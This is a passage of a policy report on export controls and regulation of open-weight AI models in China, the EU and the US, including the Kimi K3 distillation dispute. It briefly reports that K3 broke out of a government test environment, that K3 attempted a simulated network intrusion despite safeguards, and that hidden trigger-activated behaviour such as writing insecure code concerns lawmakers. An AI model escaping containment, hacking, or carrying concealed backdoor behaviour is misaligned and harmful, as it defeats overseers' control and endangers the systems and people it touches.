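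Two days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing" (IThome, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The dates suggest that DeepInfer was the open-source release, but the account doesn't name the products or make clear which company did what.

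If the account is accurate, registration took less than a week for two well-known companies. The account also suggests that the ministry expects developers to register open-source releases, which the list of triggers doesn't clearly require. However, state media had good reason to publicise two quick cases, and nobody has reported how smaller developers fared. Because the two companies only had to file a form, their experience can't show how quickly officials would grant a licence they could refuse.

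Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Tencent reduced these abilities in Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

These releases followed the draft, which gives developers a reason to make such changes because it would ban exports of AI that can write advanced attack code and require a licence for strong vulnerability-finding tools. But developers had other reasons to be careful. The American security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of its test environment in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Tencent's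 chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly in November that models would soon be capable of real harm. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries announced anything, and had first reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Ding and Anderson quote nobody at a lab who attributes a change to the draft.

The link to the missing Qwen weights is even weaker. Nothing in force in November prevented Alibaba from publishing them, and the final rule would offer it an automatic licence. A company can also make more money from a flagship model when customers have to use its servers. The draft slightly favours hosting because only publishing needs a licence, which might influence a cautious legal department. Alibaba's next few releases will be better evidence. If it still withholds only its largest models after the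 licences prove quick, the explanation is probably commercial.

ChinaTalk expects the draft to have the opposite effect until the catalogue becomes final, by encouraging developers to release sooner. Anything a lab publishes before then is permanently outside the controls. DeepInfer's release might be an example, though DeepSeek could just as easily have planned the date months earlier.

### What the ministries may be after

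The commerce ministry defends the measures by arguing that some AI technology could help terrorists or hostile groups attack sensitive systems, so the government must prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also presents open source as a way to share AI's benefits. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the spokesperson describing AI as a driver of "shared prosperity and common security". The ministry promises to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and denies that the measures target any country.

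The security argument fits the prohibited entries well but the restricted ones less well, because the automatic licence would in principle cover all the restricted entries. For example, a tool that finds software vulnerabilities is restricted, so a company would face a full review to sell it to one foreign customer but could request an automatic licence to release it as open source to anyone, including hackers. The ministries may intend to refuse such requests once they write the eligibility rules, in which case the licence will be less automatic than the ministry's explanation suggests.

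Chinese analysts put more weight on know-how. Those interviewed for Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to prevent the outflow of its core technologies. Much of the list supports this view, since it covers the chip designs, cluster techniques, training methods and checkpoints that a competitor would need to build its own model. Open-weight developers usually keep most of these private. Xi Jinping wouldn't separate this aim from security, since he described strict protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security in a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk. Still, the draft protects know-how only from sale and private transfer. A company may give away the same secrets to everyone, apparently with an automatic licence, and the ministries seem willing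 to accept that for the sake of the open-source industry.

Others see the move as preparation for a trade conflict. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press it could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. ChinaTalk describes the recent catalogues as a toolbox of foreign dependencies that Beijing could exploit. Colville thinks the immediate priority is monitoring, but adds that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay or block releases. The rare-earth controls of April 2025 are a precedent, since slow licensing alone severely disrupted supplies to foreign industry.

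The comparison with rare earths is limited because a rare-earth licence covers a shipment to a particular buyer. Officials can approve one country's orders and delay another's, but they can't choose who gets a public release. Beijing couldn't keep the next Kimi from American companies without also keeping it from Brazil and Indonesia, and Moonshot would lose the foreign users it gained by releasing open weights.

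The ministry could bargain much more easily over private transfers and installations abroad, because it would know who the recipient is. It has already said it will offer "more convenience and support" for exports that serve cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a customer's location could affect how quickly a licence arrives.

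## The European Union: dual-use law and the AI Act

The European Union regulates open-weight models mainly when they enter the European market, through the AI Act of 2024, which applies wherever the developer is based. EU export law would treat uploading model weights as an export if they were on the EU's control list, but they aren't. The EU also has no equivalent of China's proposed licence for uploads, or of the model-weights entry that the United States removed from its control list in November 2026.

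### How European export control works

Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires a licence to send listed items out of the EU. All 27 member states share one list, Annex I, but national authorities decide on the licences and punish violations. "Export" includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so a French lab that posted a listed file on a public website would be exporting it. The Regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so its controls depend mostly on where the file goes, not on the nationality of the person who sees it.

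Unlisted items can need a licence too, under a catch-all in Article 4. It applies when a national authority informs an exporter that an item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military equipment. This resembles an American is-informed letter. An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authority. Sixteen member states, not including Germany, France or the Netherlands, also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

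Like other export controls, the catch-all suits private deliveries much better than public releases. Officials could argue that publicly posted weights "may be intended" for a missile programme because its engineers will be able to download them, but the same argument would cover almost any useful software.

Member states can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Other member states may then require a licence for the same items, in which case the authority informs the exporter, according to *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. German officials can also restrict an individual transaction, whether or not the item is on a control list, to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. This power is probably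 the closest European equivalent to the letters Anthropic received, although it hasn't been tested on an upload of weights.

### Are weights on any European list?

No current entry in the common list appears to cover the weights of a general-purpose model. The obvious place for one would be Category 4, which covers computers. The November 2025 version of the list, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), mentions "weights" in that category, but in a technical note on neural computers, which are machines whose hardware adjusts the connections between its components. The weights of a general-purpose model are not such a machine, because they are a file of numbers that runs on ordinary chips.

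Weights also fit badly into the list's general definitions. "Software" means a collection of programs, which are sequences of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. "Technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods. Weights seem closer to this definition, because the information can take the form of "models, formulae, algorithms, tables", but it still has to relate to something on the list.

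A model built for hacking could come closer to being covered. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run outside instructions. Another entry covers technology for developing intrusion software. A general-purpose model like Kimi K3 isn't specially designed for hacking, however good it is at it. A company that fine-tuned an open model only to write such attacks, and sold the result abroad, would be more likely to fall under these controls, though it could still argue that its weights are neither software nor technology.

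National lists don't seem to fill the gap. Germany's additions include quantum computers, cryogenic equipment and trucks for North Korea. Latvia lists software made for intelligence services to covertly extract, destroy or change information on computers, which might cover a very specialised hacking model. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes newer lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's is the most relevant to AI. It covers high-performance chips such as GPUs, along with related computers and technology, but not the models that run on them.

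### What "in the public domain" means

If the EU listed weights, published ones would probably be exempt, because the controls don't apply to software or technology "in the public domain", which the list defines as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Lester notes that the list's general notes and definitions also apply to the national lists in the compilation. The exemption covers published encryption software, for which the United States still has special rules.

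As in American law, limits on using the weights shouldn't defeat the public-domain exemption, but limits on redistributing them probably should. However, the European definition adds that copyright restrictions don't take an item out of the public domain, and most model licences are copyright licences. A developer could use this to defend even conditions on redistribution. But nobody knows whether copyright protects weights at all, since a machine computes them. If it doesn't, the conditions are only contractual, and the copyright wording doesn't help the developer.

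The first upload is a harder problem, because the definition covers items that somebody "has" made available, and making a file available abroad is itself an export. An authority could therefore argue that a listed file needs a licence on the day of release and becomes exempt only afterwards.

The Dutch government took this position in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, rejecting the argument that the exemptions for public-domain information and basic research applied. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds and left the main question open. A European government that wanted to license the first publication of model weights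 would first have to add them to a control list. The case would still give it a better starting point than BIS would have, because the American definition explicitly includes manuscripts submitted for publication.

### AI in the Commission's economic-security work

The Commission has treated AI as a security concern for several years without proposing to add model weights to the EU's dual-use control list. In October 2023 it named AI as one of four technologies that most urgently needed a risk assessment. In January 2025 it asked member states to review European companies' investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology.

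The EU's main contribution to export controls has been to change how items get onto its control list. It long copied decisions from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any one member can block an addition and Russia is a member. A Commission White Paper of January 2024 proposed adding items that had been held up in this way, and the update of November 2025 did so after all EU member states had agreed to control them. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes this as a shift in export-control policy. The additions include quantum computers and computers containing certain advanced chips. The EU could now list model weights in the same way without Russia's consent, though its own members would still need to agree.

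It has shown no sign of doing so. The next update took effect on 20 November 2026, one day after the United States delisted weights. AEB's *Check your material master* lists the main additions. They include chip-making equipment, more types of integrated circuit, ceramic powder and certain information-security libraries, but no AI models.

The Commission is also evaluating the whole Regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that a public consultation ran until 15 October, and that the Commission thinks changes may be needed to address emerging threats while reducing paperwork for business. The evaluation is a natural opportunity to propose a European equivalent of 4E091. The existing system mostly handles conventional trade. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states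 that member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 exports. Nuclear items and information security made up the largest shares of the individual and general licences by value.

### What the AI Act asks of every model, and what open ones escape

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The company that develops such a model and places it on the European market is its "provider", wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity.

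A provider has four basic duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of its training data, using a Commission template that covers, among other things, the most heavily scraped websites. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

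Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data. These requirements may be the least welcome for developers who publish their weights but disclose little about their data.

To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, so the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Act is stricter about the licence, which must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, restricts users above a certain size, or requires a separate commercial licence for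 particular uses. Developers may require credit and include proportionate safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to the public. They can't charge for the model, but they can sell a hosted version if the same model is freely available elsewhere.

Kimi K3's weights are probably in the public domain under EU export controls, but the model doesn't count as open source under the AI Act because it has special terms for large resellers.

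### Above 10^25 operations

None of the exemptions apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American control and the Chinese draft. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach.

European lawmakers withheld the exemptions from these models because publishing the weights doesn't reduce the dangers and may add to them. The documentation duties mostly serve transparency, and an open release already provides some of that. But the release doesn't show whether the developer checked if the model could help someone make a pathogen.

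The lower threshold covers models that the American one would not have covered. By the rule of thumb given earlier, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would pass the lower threshold after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained an earlier generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for this model, the total would be around 2×10^25 operations, which matches the estimates for the largest Chinese training runs.

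The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open models after release, and instead encourages early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Code also waives its security measures for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is similar to the moving threshold in the American control of 2025, but the Code compares models' capabilities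 rather than the computation used to train them, which avoids the odd results of the American version.

### A Chinese model downloaded in Europe

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou posts a new model on Hugging Face, and a bank in Lyon and a software company in Munich download it. Under the AI Act, the laboratory is the provider, because it developed the model and made it available in the EU. Hugging Face only hosts the file. The laboratory's obligations depend on the model's licence and the size of the training run.

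| Duty | Fully open licence, 0.8×10^25 operations | Licence like K3's, 0.8×10^25 | Any licence, 2×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

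The bank doesn't become a provider by running the model. The Munich company might become one by training the model further, but under the guidelines only if it used more than a third of the original training computation. For the largest model in the table, that is about 6.7×10^24 operations. The chip in the earlier example, at 4×10^14 operations a second, would need about 530 years to perform them, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold.

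The answer changes if the laboratory's licence clearly excludes Europe, as Tencent's does for some of its Hunyuan models. If the Munich company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the guidelines treat the company as the model's provider. It would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen, and it might also be breaching the licence.

### If the laboratory supplies nothing

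The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3's weights were released on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could enforce the duties, but the duties already applied to the model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not change the open-source exemptions or the 10^25 presumption.

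If the laboratory ignores its duties, the Commission can demand information and fine the laboratory up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate the model, which is easier than evaluating a closed model because officials can download it, but the download doesn't give them the training data or the records of safety tests. The Commission can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

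These powers work well against a company with European offices, customers or bank accounts, but a laboratory with none of these can leave a fine unpaid. The Commission could ask Hugging Face to take the file down, and large European customers would probably avoid a model it had declared unlawful, but copies would remain on other sites and on European computers.

An Italian data-protection case shows the likely pattern. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights and run them on their own computers. Moonshot has more to lose than DeepSeek had then, because it sells access to K3 and wants European computing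 capacity.

### The European argument over openness

European developers have objected to the Act's burdens since before its adoption. In 2023 Hugging Face, the German research group LAION and several other organisations asked lawmakers not to impose duties designed for large companies on people who develop models together in public. Later that year France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. France was home to Mistral, a young company known for its open-weight models. The exemptions met part of these demands, but they don't help a European company that wants to publish a model as good as the best Chinese ones, because training it would take more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Mistral nevertheless agreed to the Code of Practice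 that month.

The developers' best argument is that enforcement would be unequal, because Mistral can't ignore a fine but a Chinese laboratory with no European business might. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. Raising it would ease the problem but would also exempt the Chinese models.

Safety researchers think the Act's requirements for open releases are too weak. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, want developers to publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks, and to give access in stages otherwise. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also worry that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

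Tests of K3 support part of this case. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in which K3 attacked a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The closed models ran with some safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not how they perform as normally offered. Even so, a risk assessment before release seems worthwhile for an open model that can sometimes break into a weakly defended network.

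Open-weight models also appeal to governments that want independence from foreign suppliers. After the American shutdown of Fable in June, running a model on one's own machines looked safer than subscribing to one. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 had already encouraged public bodies to choose European and open-source AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control where models run and what data they use, but can't train models at the pace of the leaders, because the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. They recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several, along with guaranteed access to foreign models and shared regional capacity.

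That hedge currently relies heavily on Chinese laboratories, which are also the developers most likely not to comply with the AI Act. If the Commission ordered one of them to withdraw a model, the bank in Lyon would keep its copy but might have to explain to its regulator why it was still using it. If the Commission did nothing, European developers could fairly complain that only they have to follow the rules.

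## Chinese open-weight models in the United States: bans considered and limits imposed

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act that lets officials order a general-purpose model off the market. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials who wanted to keep it out of American companies had to look at tools that Congress created for other purposes: export blacklists, sanctions, a power to block risky foreign technology, and rules on what federal agencies may buy. By early December 2026, only the purchasing rules restricted anyone's use of a Chinese model. A private American company could still download K3, alter it and build products on it.

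### The distillation charge

K3 worried Washington because it performed so well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). K3 also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, while costing 40 percent less.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation, in a covert, industrial-scale operation. He also accused Moonshot of using export-restricted NVIDIA chips in Thailand. The same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms could face sanctions and Entity List designations if their distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. According to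 ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had denied the accusation a day earlier and credited K3's gains to its architecture.

American companies had been complaining for months. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to The Business Times, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges by September and blamed several developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai.

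The US government set out its case on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly points out that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

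Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for only about eighteen days before K3's launch on 16 July because of the June export order. Several researchers told CNN they doubted that this was long enough for distillation on the alleged scale, according to ComplexDiscovery. But Chan told Lin that distillation matters mainly in the later stages of training. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable to refine K3, though not for most of the work on a model that size. The agencies also list many older Claude and GPT models that Moonshot could have used for longer.

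Another part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. They may mean later versions released under the same names. Chinese labs have probably distilled American models, since two companies and three agencies describe similar methods. It is still unknown how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

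### China's replies and the technical defences

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. It also objected to the geographic limits in American companies' user agreements and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation.

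The ministry has a point that distillation is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. The comparison with American companies that distil Chinese models is weaker, because a lab that publishes its weights usually permits others to build on them, and Anthropic has not given that permission. The ministry's replies also don't address the alleged fake accounts.

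The agencies recommended only defensive measures. They advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to the last measure because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic announced its own defences in October. It stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that expose the model's reasoning, and it began charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. It says these and other measures cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). The former White House AI czar David Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. In April, Kratsios had predicted that models built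 by distillation might not keep their abilities as detection improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 gives that prediction some support, since a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these defences.

Stout argues, largely correctly, that the alleged conduct was a failure of account security and had nothing to do with open weights. A Chinese lab could distil Fable and keep the resulting model closed, and a ban on downloads wouldn't stop it. Publishing the weights does spread whatever the lab took to everyone else, but by then the original developer has already lost control of it.

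### The Entity List

Before K3 appeared, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou found in mid-October that the administration still hadn't listed anyone over distillation.

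In late November BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, along with Megaspeed and five other companies, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the listing. The listing does not affect whether Americans may use Alibaba's Qwen models.

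An Entity List designation restricts what goes to the listed company, and officials usually presume that they will refuse a licence, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes for the November listings. It does not block Americans from downloading a listed lab's models, because that technology comes from the company, and published weights are outside the EAR in any case. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe a designation as blocking American access to a lab's technology.

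BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Eighteen months later, its GLM-5.2 was one of the five most-used models on OpenRouter.

A listing would still hurt Moonshot by cutting off American software, equipment and unpublished technical help. BIS can also attach a Footnote 4 designation, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, but it didn't do so for Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the omission matters little for advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide. For Moonshot, which rents much of its computing, the November chip rule probably has more effect than a listing would. American companies might also stop using K3 out of caution, even though a listing wouldn't require them to.

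### Sending improvements back to a listed lab

Suppose BIS lists Moonshot on the usual terms, which cover every item subject to the EAR. A software company in Ohio downloads K3, fine-tunes it to write insurance software, and finds that the new version makes fewer mistakes than the original.

The company needs no licence to download the weights or fine-tune them on its own machines. But its new weights are subject to the EAR because they are unpublished and located in the United States. Sending them privately to Moonshot would be an export to a listed party, so the company would need a licence and should expect a refusal, even if it charged nothing and Moonshot had created most of what is in the file.

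The company could instead post the new weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The weights would then count as published, and Moonshot could download them too. If the company also sent Moonshot private notes on its training method, sending those notes could be a separate export of technology and need its own licence.

The table compares these results with what would happen under Treasury sanctions.

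| What the Ohio company does | If Moonshot is on the Entity List | If Moonshot is under full sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads K3 from Hugging Face and runs it | No licence | Disputed |
| Posts its fine-tuned weights for anyone to download | No licence | Disputed |
| Sends those weights to Moonshot privately | Licence, probably refused | Forbidden, unless a court treats the weights as exempt information |
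| Pays Moonshot for the right to resell access to K3 | No licence for the payment | Forbidden |
| Ships Moonshot a server | Licence, probably refused | Forbidden |

Helping a Chinese lab privately can be risky even when the lab isn't listed. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance, mainly about advanced chips, that also covers Americans who provide "support" for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China. According to WilmerHale, the licence restrictions apply if the American knows the work may assist such training. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds that support can include performing a contract, and that deliberately not asking is no defence. A contract to improve Moonshot's next model seems much closer to what BIS had in mind than a public upload does.

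### Commerce's power over foreign technology

To restrict the download itself, the government would need a rule on what Americans may acquire or use. The closest existing authority is the Commerce Department's power over information technology from "foreign adversaries", which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies that Americans already had.

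The regulations define a transaction broadly, to include installing and using foreign technology and hosting applications for consumers to download. On paper, then, Commerce could forbid Hugging Face from offering K3 to Americans, or companies from installing it.

Commerce's regulations rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is a bigger obstacle because it exempts informational materials. Stout points out that courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Whether it covers weights is unsettled. If judges accept Rozenshtein's view that weights mainly instruct machines, the government would have a decent case against even a free download. As with sanctions, its case would be stronger against cloud companies that pay Moonshot.

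Kaspersky is also an imperfect precedent because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded weights file gets no updates and can't contact anyone by itself. The worry about weights is hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour. That is a reason to test the models and limit where they run, but cutting off the developer wouldn't remove hidden behaviour from copies that people already have.

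Commerce officials circulated draft rules that would have used the supply-chain power against Chinese open models, according to ChinaTechNews, which summarises reporting by Axios. The drafts stalled because other officials feared they would harm innovation. The administration also considered an executive order that would have made American companies hosting Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if attackers compromised them. The order would have applied to the large cloud companies but not to anyone running a private copy, so it might have moved users away from the providers best placed to notice abuse.

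By July several opponents of tighter rules had left the administration. The remaining officials reportedly preferred a slower approach that used government purchasing, security warnings and the threat of listings to make Chinese models less attractive.

### Government purchasing and bills in Congress

The limits Washington has imposed apply to government purchasing. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security signed an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and not to buy more. It did not publish the order until 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). The order relies on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. It does not cover the Pentagon, which Congress had already barred, in the defence bill for 2026, from using DeepSeek.

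The order also covers other companies' products if they are "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department's reasons give little support for this. They include DeepSeek's servers in China and the personal data it collects when users sign up, which are problems with DeepSeek's own app. An American contractor can run downloaded weights on a server in Virginia without sending any data to China. The department could still worry about hidden behaviour in the weights, but Freedom Bunker reports that the order doesn't lay out the underlying evidence.

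Two proposals in Congress would go further:

- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar all federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai.

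Section 1651 would also cover "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, merging it with other models, or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save space). If China's commerce ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models on a large scale, the clause could cover some American models. It would also be hard to enforce, because a finished product may show little trace of the model it was built on, and companies don't always disclose which model they started from.

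Neither proposal was law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators were still combining the two on 4 December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on chips and chip-making equipment, but doesn't mention section 1651. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the section has a realistic chance of becoming law if it survives the negotiations. The FIREWALL Act will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

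In their report of 20 November, the House committees call for further limits. Their twelve recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The two Republican chairmen also want to stop cybersecurity grants from paying for these models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They don't propose banning ordinary companies from using the models. Democrats will control both houses from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so other people will decide what happens to the recommendations.

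The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later spent billions to remove it. The comparison is fair for a company that has built its main product on Chinese weights. Many other users could switch more easily, since a program that calls K3 through a cloud service can often call a different model after a small code change.

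### The industry letter

While officials discussed sanctions, much of the American technology industry publicly opposed restrictions. On 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked President Trump not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a three-page letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

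ComplexDiscovery counted 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined within a day, and the list later grew to 77. Anthropic and Amazon didn't sign.

Most of the signatories stood to gain from what they asked for. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run models themselves. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather not pay for closed models. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but also publish smaller open ones, so they had little to lose by signing. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic sells only closed models and says it is a victim of distillation. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, although its cloud business also hosts open models.

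Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disagreed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also help Anthropic against its competitors. Sacks had already complained that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate open-source competition.

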